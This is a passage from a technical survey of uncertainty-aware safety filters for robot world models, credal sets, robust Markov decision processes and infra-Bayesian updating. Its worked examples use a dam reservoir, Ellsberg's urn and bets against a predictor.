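where ε is the calibrated threshold, u is the uncertainty of the step that led to z, and κ is a positive scale factor. An unfamiliar step now counts as a failure, and the robot steers clear of states from which it could not avoid one.

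Suppose the dam's reservoir is filling so fast that by tomorrow only a release of 90 units will keep it from overflowing. A rule against releases above 60 would change nothing today, but reachability analysis would already give tomorrow's state a negative value, so the filter would start releasing 60 units while that is still enough.

For a robot with cameras, nobody can compute V exactly. Seo and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on rollouts of at most 20 or 30 steps inside the world model, and they say plainly that the finished filter has no formal safety guarantee. They also describe a further rule for cases where even the fallback action scores above the threshold. The robot then stops and asks for human help. (Unlike MOReL's HALT, this stops the real machine.)

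### Results with cars, blocks and Jenga

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. In one test, a car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. Balanced accuracy was 0.94 for UNISafe and 0.84 for LatentSafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car heading toward the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. UNISafe had no advantage across all of the roughly 10,000 possible starts, where it kept the car safe 97% of the time and LatentSafe 98%.

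UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe was larger when the data covered less of the hazard. Without any random drives, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, and UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97.

The car results are limited because they depend on information a real robot would not have. The car was safe outside the picture frame, but the images there were unfamiliar, so the filter would have treated a successful escape as a failure. To prevent this, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty term outside the frame. Without that information, a real robot's filter would have to treat harmless unfamiliar places like dangerous ones.

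In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
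| UNISafe with the cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by half compared with no filter, and by a third compared with a filter that ignores uncertainty. A cruder measure that doesn't separate disagreement from noise had slightly fewer failures but left far more runs unfinished, so the separation mainly helped the robot complete its task. The share of unfinished runs also varied with the policy being supervised. When the arm followed a policy trained by imitation, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of runs remained unfinished. LatentSafe raised that policy's failures to 51%, apparently because its fallback actions were worse than the mistakes they replaced. This is plausible because the filter was trained on examples in which blocks and cars teleported.

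Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a MOPO-style penalty on the same uncertainty score. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and adding UNISafe as a filter reduced this to 26%. They conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety. The evidence is thin, since they report only one penalty strength, λ, and the dam example shows how much can depend on it.

A real robot arm played Jenga, pulling a block out of a tower without knocking it over. The world model learned from 720 runs, including 90 failures. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, with a filter in place. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter intervention threshold to make the comparison fairer. Since every replayed sequence had ended in collapse, this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would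 disrupt a run that was going well. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could still play the game with UNISafe on. The filter also kept working when the target block changed color, and it halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data.

Some of the unfinished runs may occur because these filters either let an action through or replace it completely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a robot that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. With a filter that switched abruptly to its fallback, 38% of runs succeeded safely, compared with 80% for a filter that changed the proposed action only as much as necessary.

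### Can a detector learn what it has never seen?

UNISafe's detector learns from familiar examples and must recognize inputs unlike them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines when this kind of detection can be learned. It identifies a condition that every learnable case must meet and proves several impossibility theorems, but notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

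In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe more exactly when a learner can detect unfamiliar inputs. The learner draws samples from a familiar distribution. It then receives inputs from a mixture of that distribution and an unfamiliar one, and must tell which distribution each input came from. No learner can do this perfectly if the two distributions overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it can be impossible even when they don't overlap, however many samples the learner draws, because any finite set of samples fits infinitely many familiar distributions with different borders.

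Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept new inputs that are within τ of a recorded sample and reject all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the samples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, one can calculate in advance how many samples are enough. A limit on how abruptly the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution can change has a similar effect.

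With τ = 5 units and dense records from 20 to 60, the dam's detector would accept releases from 15 to 65 and reject 90. Whether 65 counts as familiar depends on τ, which the engineers can't estimate from the records because they contain no unfamiliar releases. They have to base τ on something else, perhaps hydraulics.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard tests partly because those tests use familiar and unfamiliar examples that are far apart. A planner is probably a harder test, because its search favors plans that the model overrates, and some of those may lie just inside the border. The theory also covers only whether an input is familiar, and a model can be wrong about familiar transitions too, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. The Swiss river-flow networks, for example, were wrong about large flows that were within the range of their records.

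### Detectors for newer world models

Detectors differ in what they measure, and few studies compare them on the same robot. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data center and sometimes drops them. They set every threshold using only normal runs. The width of their world model's predictions classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, a density model 89.3%, and the gap between the predicted and observed next state 87.9%. Two common alternatives, distance from known safe examples and error in reconstructing the current image, reached only 66.4% and 61.0%. The test set had only seven normal runs and nine failures, so the order of the top three means little, but their lead over the other two is large.

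Ward and colleagues also tried the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Their score generally rose when they reduced the friction, whereas disagreement fell on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. This is possibly because Ward and colleagues' model takes a window of recent steps as input, so a block that has already slid too far changes that input.

Many recent world models generate video, and realistic video is weak evidence of a correct prediction. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that ordinary training rewards convincing pictures without controlling the errors that mislead a planner. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs that need neither labels nor extra training. They trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three scores:

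- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again;
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation;
- how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise.

After adjusting for the amount of motion in a scene, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the error of the predicted video. Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors depend mainly on data coverage. As evidence, they used the first score to choose where to collect data in ten new tasks. With 50 runs per task, performance rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same number of expert runs gave 0.362.

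The correlation is an average over many kinds of error, and the first score would probably miss some of them, such as the teleporting car. It takes only the predicted state as input, and a car that has jumped to an ordinary position makes an ordinary image, which re-encoding would probably leave almost unchanged. The third score can also mislead, because agreement between random starts may just mean that the model produces too little variety. *CaliBench* (2026) tested six leading video models on scenes with known odds, such as the roll of a die, and found that their outputs concentrated on a few of the possible outcomes.

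Other groups train the detector separately. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares generated video with recordings of the same actions and trains a network to predict, from the video and the actions, how far each short clip can be trusted. *FARM* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains a small network to find signs of failure in its internal states. *Foresight* (2026) also uses internal states, and calibrates its threshold on successful runs. A trained detector can pick up errors that simple disagreement misses, but it is also a learned model with its own confident region. Detectors that work on latent states also depend on what information the encoder keeps. If a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, a filter must treat them the same way, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes.

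*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) is the most direct test of UNISafe by another group. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside. In a simulated robot-arm task with changed timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

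Cao and Bansal propose a filter that measures the model's prediction error at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. The filter adjusts the radius through a target rate for errors that exceed it, initially 20%. Each time an error exceeds the radius, the target falls by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the radius. Each time an error stays inside, the target rises by 1 point. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

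They also replayed recorded runs of a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their filter prevented many of the failures, twice as many as the best rival. When the arm jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, UNISafe also did well, because the ensemble flagged the action as unfamiliar.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. It can respond to a slippery floor after a step or two of sliding, which is often soon enough for a robot that checks its cameras many times a second. At the dam, the first prediction error for a release of 90 units would appear only after the water was already in the river.

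## What do sets of probabilities add to a single measure of uncertainty?

One can read the ensemble's five predictions for plan B as five opinions about the chance of a flood. Suppose a release of 90 units is worth 14 if the town stays dry and −26 if it floods. With a flood probability of p, the expected value is

14(1 − p) − 26p = 14 − 40p.

The two members that predict 14 then put p at zero, and those that predict 12, 8 and 2 put it at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. The penalties, bans and detectors described so far reduce this disagreement to one number. A credal set keeps the whole range by treating every flood probability between 0 and 0.30 as admissible, so plan B's expected value ranges from 2 to 14. The lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives, and the upper expectation is the largest. For plan A they are 5.9 and 6.1.

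Because the set is convex, it also includes probabilities that no member predicted, such as 0.22. These don't change the worst case, since an average of expected values cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of the theory in books published in 1980 and 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a credal set as a committee in which each member has precise probabilities and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

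The main argument for sets of probabilities is that a single probability cannot distinguish known odds from unknown ones. If a coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, 0.5 is a well-supported estimate. For an untossed coin of unknown bias, 0.5 reflects only the lack of any reason to favor heads or tails. A credal set can represent the first case as the single value 0.5 and the second as the whole range from 0 to 1.

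The difference can affect choices. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. If the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, both preferences follow from comparing worst cases, which are 1/3 against 0 in the first choice and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second. (Not everyone considers these preferences rational. One alternative explanation is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet.)

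At the dam, an engineer who wanted a single probability might spread belief evenly over the range from 0 to 0.30. The average is 0.15, which makes plan B worth 8. A thousand trial releases with 150 floods would give B the same value, and a controller that maximizes expected value would choose B in both cases. Defenders of single probabilities point out that the two cases differ later, because one new observation changes the first estimate much more than the second. But the controller has to choose before it gets that observation, which may be a flood.

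A set also contains more information than a separate range for each option. Suppose someone offers two bets on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, but together they pay 5 whatever happens. Separate uncertainty scores for the two bets don't capture this guaranteed gain, but a planner that uses the set finds it because it evaluates both bets under each distribution in it.

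Sets can also represent ignorance about how two events are related. If two of the dam's gates each jam with probability 0.1, and nobody knows whether they tend to jam together, the probability that both jam can be anything from 0 to 0.1. Assuming the jams are independent would give 0.01.

### The decision rule supplies the caution

The worst-case rule, usually called maximin, chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation, which is again plan A. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic justification for the rule in 1989.

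Maximality is more permissive. The EA Forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines it as allowing an agent to choose any option unless another option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Plan B is better than plan A when the flood probability is below about 0.20 and worse when it is above, so the controller may choose either.

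A small bonus for one plan wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the plans were tied. If plan B were worth 1 more in every case, its range would be 3 to 15 and the controller could still choose either plan. Only B would be permitted if its value rose by more than 4.1, and only A if B's value fell by more than 8.1. Within those limits, the designers need a further rule, such as "when in doubt, do what the records cover".

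A third controller could use the same set but rank plans by their upper expectations, and it would choose B, by 14 to 6.1. The credal set describes what the engineers don't know, and the decision rule determines whether that counts against a plan, so using a credal set does not by itself make a controller cautious.

An agent's choices also depend on how many decisions the rule covers at once. A maximin agent that considers the two coin bets separately refuses both, since each could be worth −10, but one that plans for both accepts them and gains a certain 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used bets like these to argue that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga later acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do forbid it.

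### Planning against the worst case

A Markov decision process is a standard model for planning over many steps. It lists states and actions, the reward for each action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each of those probability distributions with a set of distributions. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed how to compute the maximin policy for such a model.

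Researchers picture an opponent, called nature, that picks the worst distribution in the set after seeing the planner's policy. The value of a state s then satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) },

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, 𝒫(s, a) the set of admissible distributions after action a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary equation for planning with known probabilities.

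In an interval Markov decision process, each probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the minimum is easy to find by hand. Suppose on another day the dam's controller is considering a release of 60 units, and the model has three possible states for the river tomorrow.

| Tomorrow's river | Value | Limits | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded | −26 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
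| High | 4 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Low | 10 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The method is in a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Start with every state at its lower limit. The limits add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. Give as much as possible to the state with the lowest value, then to the next lowest. The flooded state takes 0.15 and reaches its upper limit, the high state takes the remaining 0.20, and the low state gets nothing more. The expected value of tomorrow's state is then

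0.20 × (−26) + 0.30 × 4 + 0.50 × 10 = 1.

If the release brings an immediate reward of 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, its worst-case value is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, while the best estimates would give 6.41. The controller repeats this worst-case calculation for every available release and takes the highest value. It would prefer a release of 40 with a worst-case value of 3.5, even if the best estimates gave that release a value of only 5. This update of one state's value is called a backup, and the algorithm repeats it for all states until the values converge.

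In preliminary experiments, Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. The sets of probabilities were designed to contain the true ones with 95% confidence. The robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary ones if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but their value under the worst probabilities in the set was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the loss is small because the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states.

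The extra computation is modest for small problems. Iyengar's robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

### The assumption that makes it tractable

The backup above minimized over tomorrow's river without considering any other state or action. This is valid only if the choice of probabilities in one place does not restrict the choices elsewhere. Researchers call this property rectangularity because the full set of possibilities is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The strictest version requires this independence across all state-action pairs, while a weaker version requires it only across states.

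Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof converts the search for a route that visits every point of a network exactly once into a problem of this kind. Grand-Clément also proves that planning by simple backups with the worst-case Bellman equation gives the right answer for all possible rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set, once made convex, is rectangular across states.

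### Sets inside a verifier

A verifier can use the same calculation to check a system that already has a policy. Programs such as PRISM and Storm compute the lowest and highest probability that an interval model meets a specification. If the lowest probability is acceptable, the system passes wherever the true probabilities lie within their intervals. Using intervals is one way to build the overapproximating models that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

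Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied it to a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle. Braking and motion follow known equations, but no equation gives the probability that the network sees the obstacle, so the researchers estimated it from data in three steps:

- They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins.
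- For each bin, they computed a confidence interval for the probability of detection.
- They widened each interval, because detection can be better at one end of a bin than at the other. To estimate by how much, they fitted a smooth curve to all the data and measured how far it rose or fell within the bin.

Each bin needs a higher confidence level than the whole model. For 95% confidence that 20 intervals are all right, each needs 99.75%. Bin size also involves a trade-off, since narrow bins contain few data points and the intervals for wide bins have to be widened more.

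Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the limits the verifier computes, with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the widening in each bin is at least as large as the real variation there. They say this assumption largely held in their case studies, and leave a theoretical treatment of it to later work.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. The limits from the full method were consistent with this crash rate for every bin width. A simpler method that used the observed detection rates without confidence intervals never produced limits that contained the true rate, and the method without the widening step worked only for narrow bins. The full method's limits are wide, especially with large bins, which may lead to a system being rejected even though it is safe enough.

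Confidence intervals taken directly from the fitted curve worked almost perfectly for an artificial detector whose true behavior followed exactly that kind of curve. For the real neural network, they failed in narrow bins because the network's behavior didn't have that shape. The intervals accounted for uncertainty about the curve's parameters, but not for the possibility that it was the wrong kind of curve.

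### How wide should the set be?

Maximin depends heavily on where the set ends. If the engineers cap plan B's flood probability at 0.21, its worst case is 5.6 and the controller chooses A, but if they lower the cap to 0.20, the worst case rises to 6 and the controller chooses B. Critics can fairly say that maximin only moves the arbitrary choice from the penalty's λ to the edge of the set.

The usual reply is that data can determine the set's boundary. When engineers build the set as a confidence region, they choose a confidence level and the data determine the width. If the set contains the true probabilities, the policy's real expected return can't be lower than its worst case over the set. That lower bound therefore holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true probabilities. The width may not need to be precise either. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that in a route-planning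 example, a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

This reply works where there are data. There are none for releases of 90 units, so a confidence interval for the flood probability runs from 0 to 1. Nine trial releases without a flood would justify a ceiling of 0.30 at 95% confidence, but the ceiling would be low enough for maximin to choose B only after 14. Until someone runs those trials, the 0.30 ceiling rests on the ensemble's extrapolation or on an expert's judgment. The pessimistic Bayesian agent, discussed later, instead builds its set from the hypotheses it considers most probable.

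Starting with the widest possible set of probabilities isn't a safe default, because ordinary updating may never narrow it. Suppose the engineers don't know whether the channel through the town can carry 90 units, and a survey gives a result that is ten times as likely if it can. A prior range of 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.53 to 0.99. But a prior range of 0 to 1 stays the same, because however strong the evidence, some members start close enough to zero to remain near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. Walley argued that a slightly narrower range, still close to total ignorance, can lead to reasonable conclusions. Another proposal is to discard members that gave the observed evidence a very low probability.

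### Worst cases that cannot happen together

Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than anything that could happen. Iyengar gives an example based on Ellsberg's urn, with green marbles in place of yellow. Someone draws a marble, announces whether it is green, and then reveals its color. A third of the marbles are red, so a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of the other colors.

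A rectangular model takes the worst-case mixture separately at each stage. At the first stage, the worst case is that there are no blue marbles, so the chance of "not green" is only 1/3. At the second, the worst case is that all 60 non-red marbles are blue, so the chance of red given "not green" is also 1/3. The worst-case probability of winning the bet is then 1/9, although every urn that fits the description gives 1/3.

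Independent worst cases also remove the benefit of learning. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two buttons leads to a reward and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which. If the wiring is fixed, the agent can press one at random and then press the right one from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this strategy is worth about 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If nature can rewire the buttons before each press, the agent can't learn from past presses, and the most it can guarantee is 2.37, by choosing at random every time.

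Whether this is too pessimistic depends on the source of the uncertainty. Iyengar considers the assumption reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may well have changed before a driver returns to the same junction, but possibly not for data networks, where packets return much sooner. At the dam, the assumption would suit uncertainty about each week's rain better than uncertainty about the channel's shape, which stays the same from week to week.

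Researchers have also looked for sets between the two extremes. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets in which the probabilities in different states are related. Grand-Clément covers a type called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how often the probabilities can depart from their estimates. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that loosening rectangularity makes the robust value less conservative but the computation harder.

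### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set less precise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a painted coin, but a warning light works too. Suppose tomorrow's inflow to the reservoir will be high with probability exactly 0.5. A light at the dam comes on when a high inflow is coming, unless it has been wired backwards, in which case it comes on when a low inflow is coming. The engineers have no idea how likely the wiring is to be correct.

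The light comes on, so the inflow will be high if the wiring is correct and low if it isn't. The probability of a high inflow therefore equals the probability that the wiring is correct, which is anything from 0 to 1. The range would also have been 0 to 1 if the light had stayed off. The engineers therefore know in advance that looking at the light will replace a precise probability of 0.5 with complete uncertainty.

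Suppose a maximin controller is considering a plan that gains 15 if the inflow is high and loses 10 if it is low, while doing nothing is worth 0. Before anyone looks at the light, the plan is worth 2.5 and the controller accepts it. Afterwards, whatever the light showed, the plan's worst case is −10 and the controller refuses it. The controller would therefore do better to pay a small sum beforehand to keep the light covered. This can't happen with a single probability, because free information never lowers the expected value of the best choice.

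Defenders of credal sets reply that each member of the committee has updated correctly. Someone who was confident in the wiring should expect a high inflow when the light is on, and someone who suspected a fault should expect a low one. The light seems irrelevant only to someone who considers both kinds of wiring equally likely. They add that the two credal sets differ even though both give the range 0 to 1, because one is conditioned on the light being on and the other on it being off.

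This is a good answer to the charge that the beliefs are irrational, but the controller still loses the 2.5 it would have received by deciding beforehand to ignore the light and keeping to that decision. Infra-Bayesianism, the subject of the next section, is designed to keep later choices consistent with such plans.

### Effects that the variables cannot express

Each of these sets contains different probabilities for the same list of events. Sometimes this is enough to cover an effect nobody thought of. If the only consequence of a weak riverbank were more frequent floods at 90 units, a wide enough range for p would include the higher probability, even if the model had no variable for the bank.

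Other omissions can't be absorbed this way. Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in 10% of camera frames, and the car crashes if it misses ten in a row. An interval model like the one above, whose states record distance and speed but not visibility, treats the misses as independent. Even if it allows a miss rate of up to 20%, the highest crash probability it can produce is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But if the misses all come from fog that blinds the detector completely on one day in ten, the car crashes on one day in ten. The average miss rate of 10% is inside the interval, but no distribution in the set includes the correlation between misses that fog causes, so the model's worst case greatly understates the risk here, although it was too pessimistic for the urn.

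Likewise, no distribution in the dam's credal set allows for long flows at 50 units washing away the bank. If the engineers became more cautious and raised the ceiling on plan B's flood probability to 1, plan B's worst case would fall to −26 while plan A's stayed at 5.9. The controller would keep releasing 50 units even if that was destroying the bank.

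## What does infra-Bayesianism offer when no hypothesis is exactly true?

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose models always leave something out. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy described it as a response to non-realizability, where the learner cannot assume that the true environment is in its hypothesis class. An earlier episode (AXRP, 2021) mentions the related difficulty that an environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do and treat it accordingly. The theory uses credal sets and maximin, but applies them to deliberately incomplete hypotheses.

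### An agent smaller than its world

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis it can consider, and shifts probability toward the ones that predict well. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why this condition usually fails. An agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. The world contains the agent's own hardware, and often other equally complex agents, so the agent cannot hold an exact description of the world.

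A commenter on Gelb's post objected that one can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But if every point in the network is connected to every other, the first function returns the number of points and the second returns 1, so a single query shows which function it is. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

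A misspecified agent's errors may be mild. Gelb considers an agent that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from one coin with a fixed bias, and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the flips actually alternate, this estimate approaches 1/2, which is the best the agent's hypotheses allow.

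But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips, 21 of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the estimate takes 11 of them to fall to 1/2. Each run misleads the agent for twice as long as the last, yet the agent grows more certain of the coin's bias. After about a million flips, it is 95% sure that the bias lies in a range 0.2 percentage points wide, and the next million flips all land on the side it considers less likely.

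*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical review of what the theory has proved, describes a stranger failure. An agent has two actions, one worse than the other, and neither affects what it observes, so it should always take the better one. Its observations spell out a message in Morse code, which promises a reward if it takes the worse action until a certain turn. The reward never comes, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, even an agent that plans perfectly by Bayesian standards keeps obeying, because the only hypotheses it has that make such messages at all likely are ones in which the promise is true. The review acknowledges that the prior is contrived, but the example shows that good performance in every world the agent considers does not guarantee good performance in other worlds.

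### Hypotheses that cover only part of the world

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every second digit of a sequence is zero can be true even if no computer could predict the other digits. A hypothesis assigns each of an agent's actions a credal set over outcomes, and the agent values the action by its lower expectation.

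The dam's engineers could write down a "records hypothesis," under which releases between 20 and 60 units behave as in the records and anything may follow from other releases. This hypothesis guarantees 5.9 for plan A. If a flood, at −26, is the worst that can happen, it guarantees only −26 for plan B. Maximin favors staying in the confident region because it ranks plans by their worst case, and the hypothesis rules out bad outcomes only within that region.

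Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the usual theory of approximate models typically requires the approximation to be good everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of a household robot's movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe people's behavior, which may change in response to the robot's earlier actions.

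Gelb uses a bet to show how much this can matter. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Omega asks one of them, and the other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that betting doesn't change the answer will always bet, because whatever the Bayesian believes about Omega, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, and betting on that answer is worth at least $0.05.

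But Omega knows the answers and predicts the Bayesian's bets, so whenever the Bayesian would get a question wrong, Omega asks such a question. If the two answers are independent, the Bayesian is right about both only a quarter of the time and loses $0.475 per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. For every way of betting, some distribution in the agent's set gives a negative expected payoff, so the agent declines to bet.

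### Why updating needs a constant

The previous section showed that a maximin agent may abandon a good plan after an observation. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing an extra number with each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out a version for finite problems. An affine measure is a pair

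(λμ, b),

where μ is an ordinary probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a weight and b ≥ 0 is a constant. If a plan has payoff f, the pair gives it the value λE[f] + b, where E is the average under μ. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and a plan is worth the lowest value that any of them gives. A credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent observes something, each pair changes as follows:

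(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 otherwise, and g is the payoff of the agent's plan. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected payoff from the histories that the observation rules out. Ordinary updating deletes those histories and rescales each distribution so that its probabilities sum to 1. The infra-Bayesian rule adds this expected payoff to b, then rescales the whole set together instead of each distribution separately, so that a payoff of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every case is worth 1.

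Ellsberg's urn, this time with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows what b does. With a prize of 1, a maximin agent again prefers betting on "black or yellow", which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, to betting on "red or yellow", which guarantees 1/3.

Someone now draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. If the urn contains k black balls, ordinary updating gives black a probability of k/(30 + k) and red a probability of 30/(30 + k). The bet on "black or yellow" is certain to lose in its worst case, k = 0, while the bet on "red or yellow" still wins with probability 1/3 in its worst case, k = 60. The agent's preference has reversed, and it would pay to swap the bet it just chose for the other one.

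Under the infra-Bayesian rule, red keeps its weight of 30/90 and black keeps k/90. Both bets would have paid 1 on yellow, so b becomes (60 − k)/90 for both. The bet on "black or yellow" is then worth

k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3

for every k. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is lowest at k = 60, where it equals 1/3. (The rescaling step changes nothing here.)

| Bet | Guarantee before the news | After ordinary updating | After infra-Bayesian updating |
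|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the urn has no black balls, a bet on "black or yellow" looks hopeless after the announcement. But yellow was most likely in that urn, so the bet had its best chance of winning through yellow there. b keeps this information, which ordinary updating discards.

The same calculation works for the dam's warning light and the plan that gains 15 with a high inflow and loses 10 with a low one. Let q be the unknown probability that the light's wiring is correct. When the light comes on, the "on" cases contribute 12.5q − 5 to the plan's value. If the controller would also have gone ahead with the light off, the constant is 7.5 − 12.5q. These add up to 2.5 for every q. Refusing now would leave only the constant, which could be as low as −5. The controller therefore goes ahead, as it would have done before looking.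 (To keep b from becoming negative, one can add 10 to every payoff, which doesn't affect the choice.)

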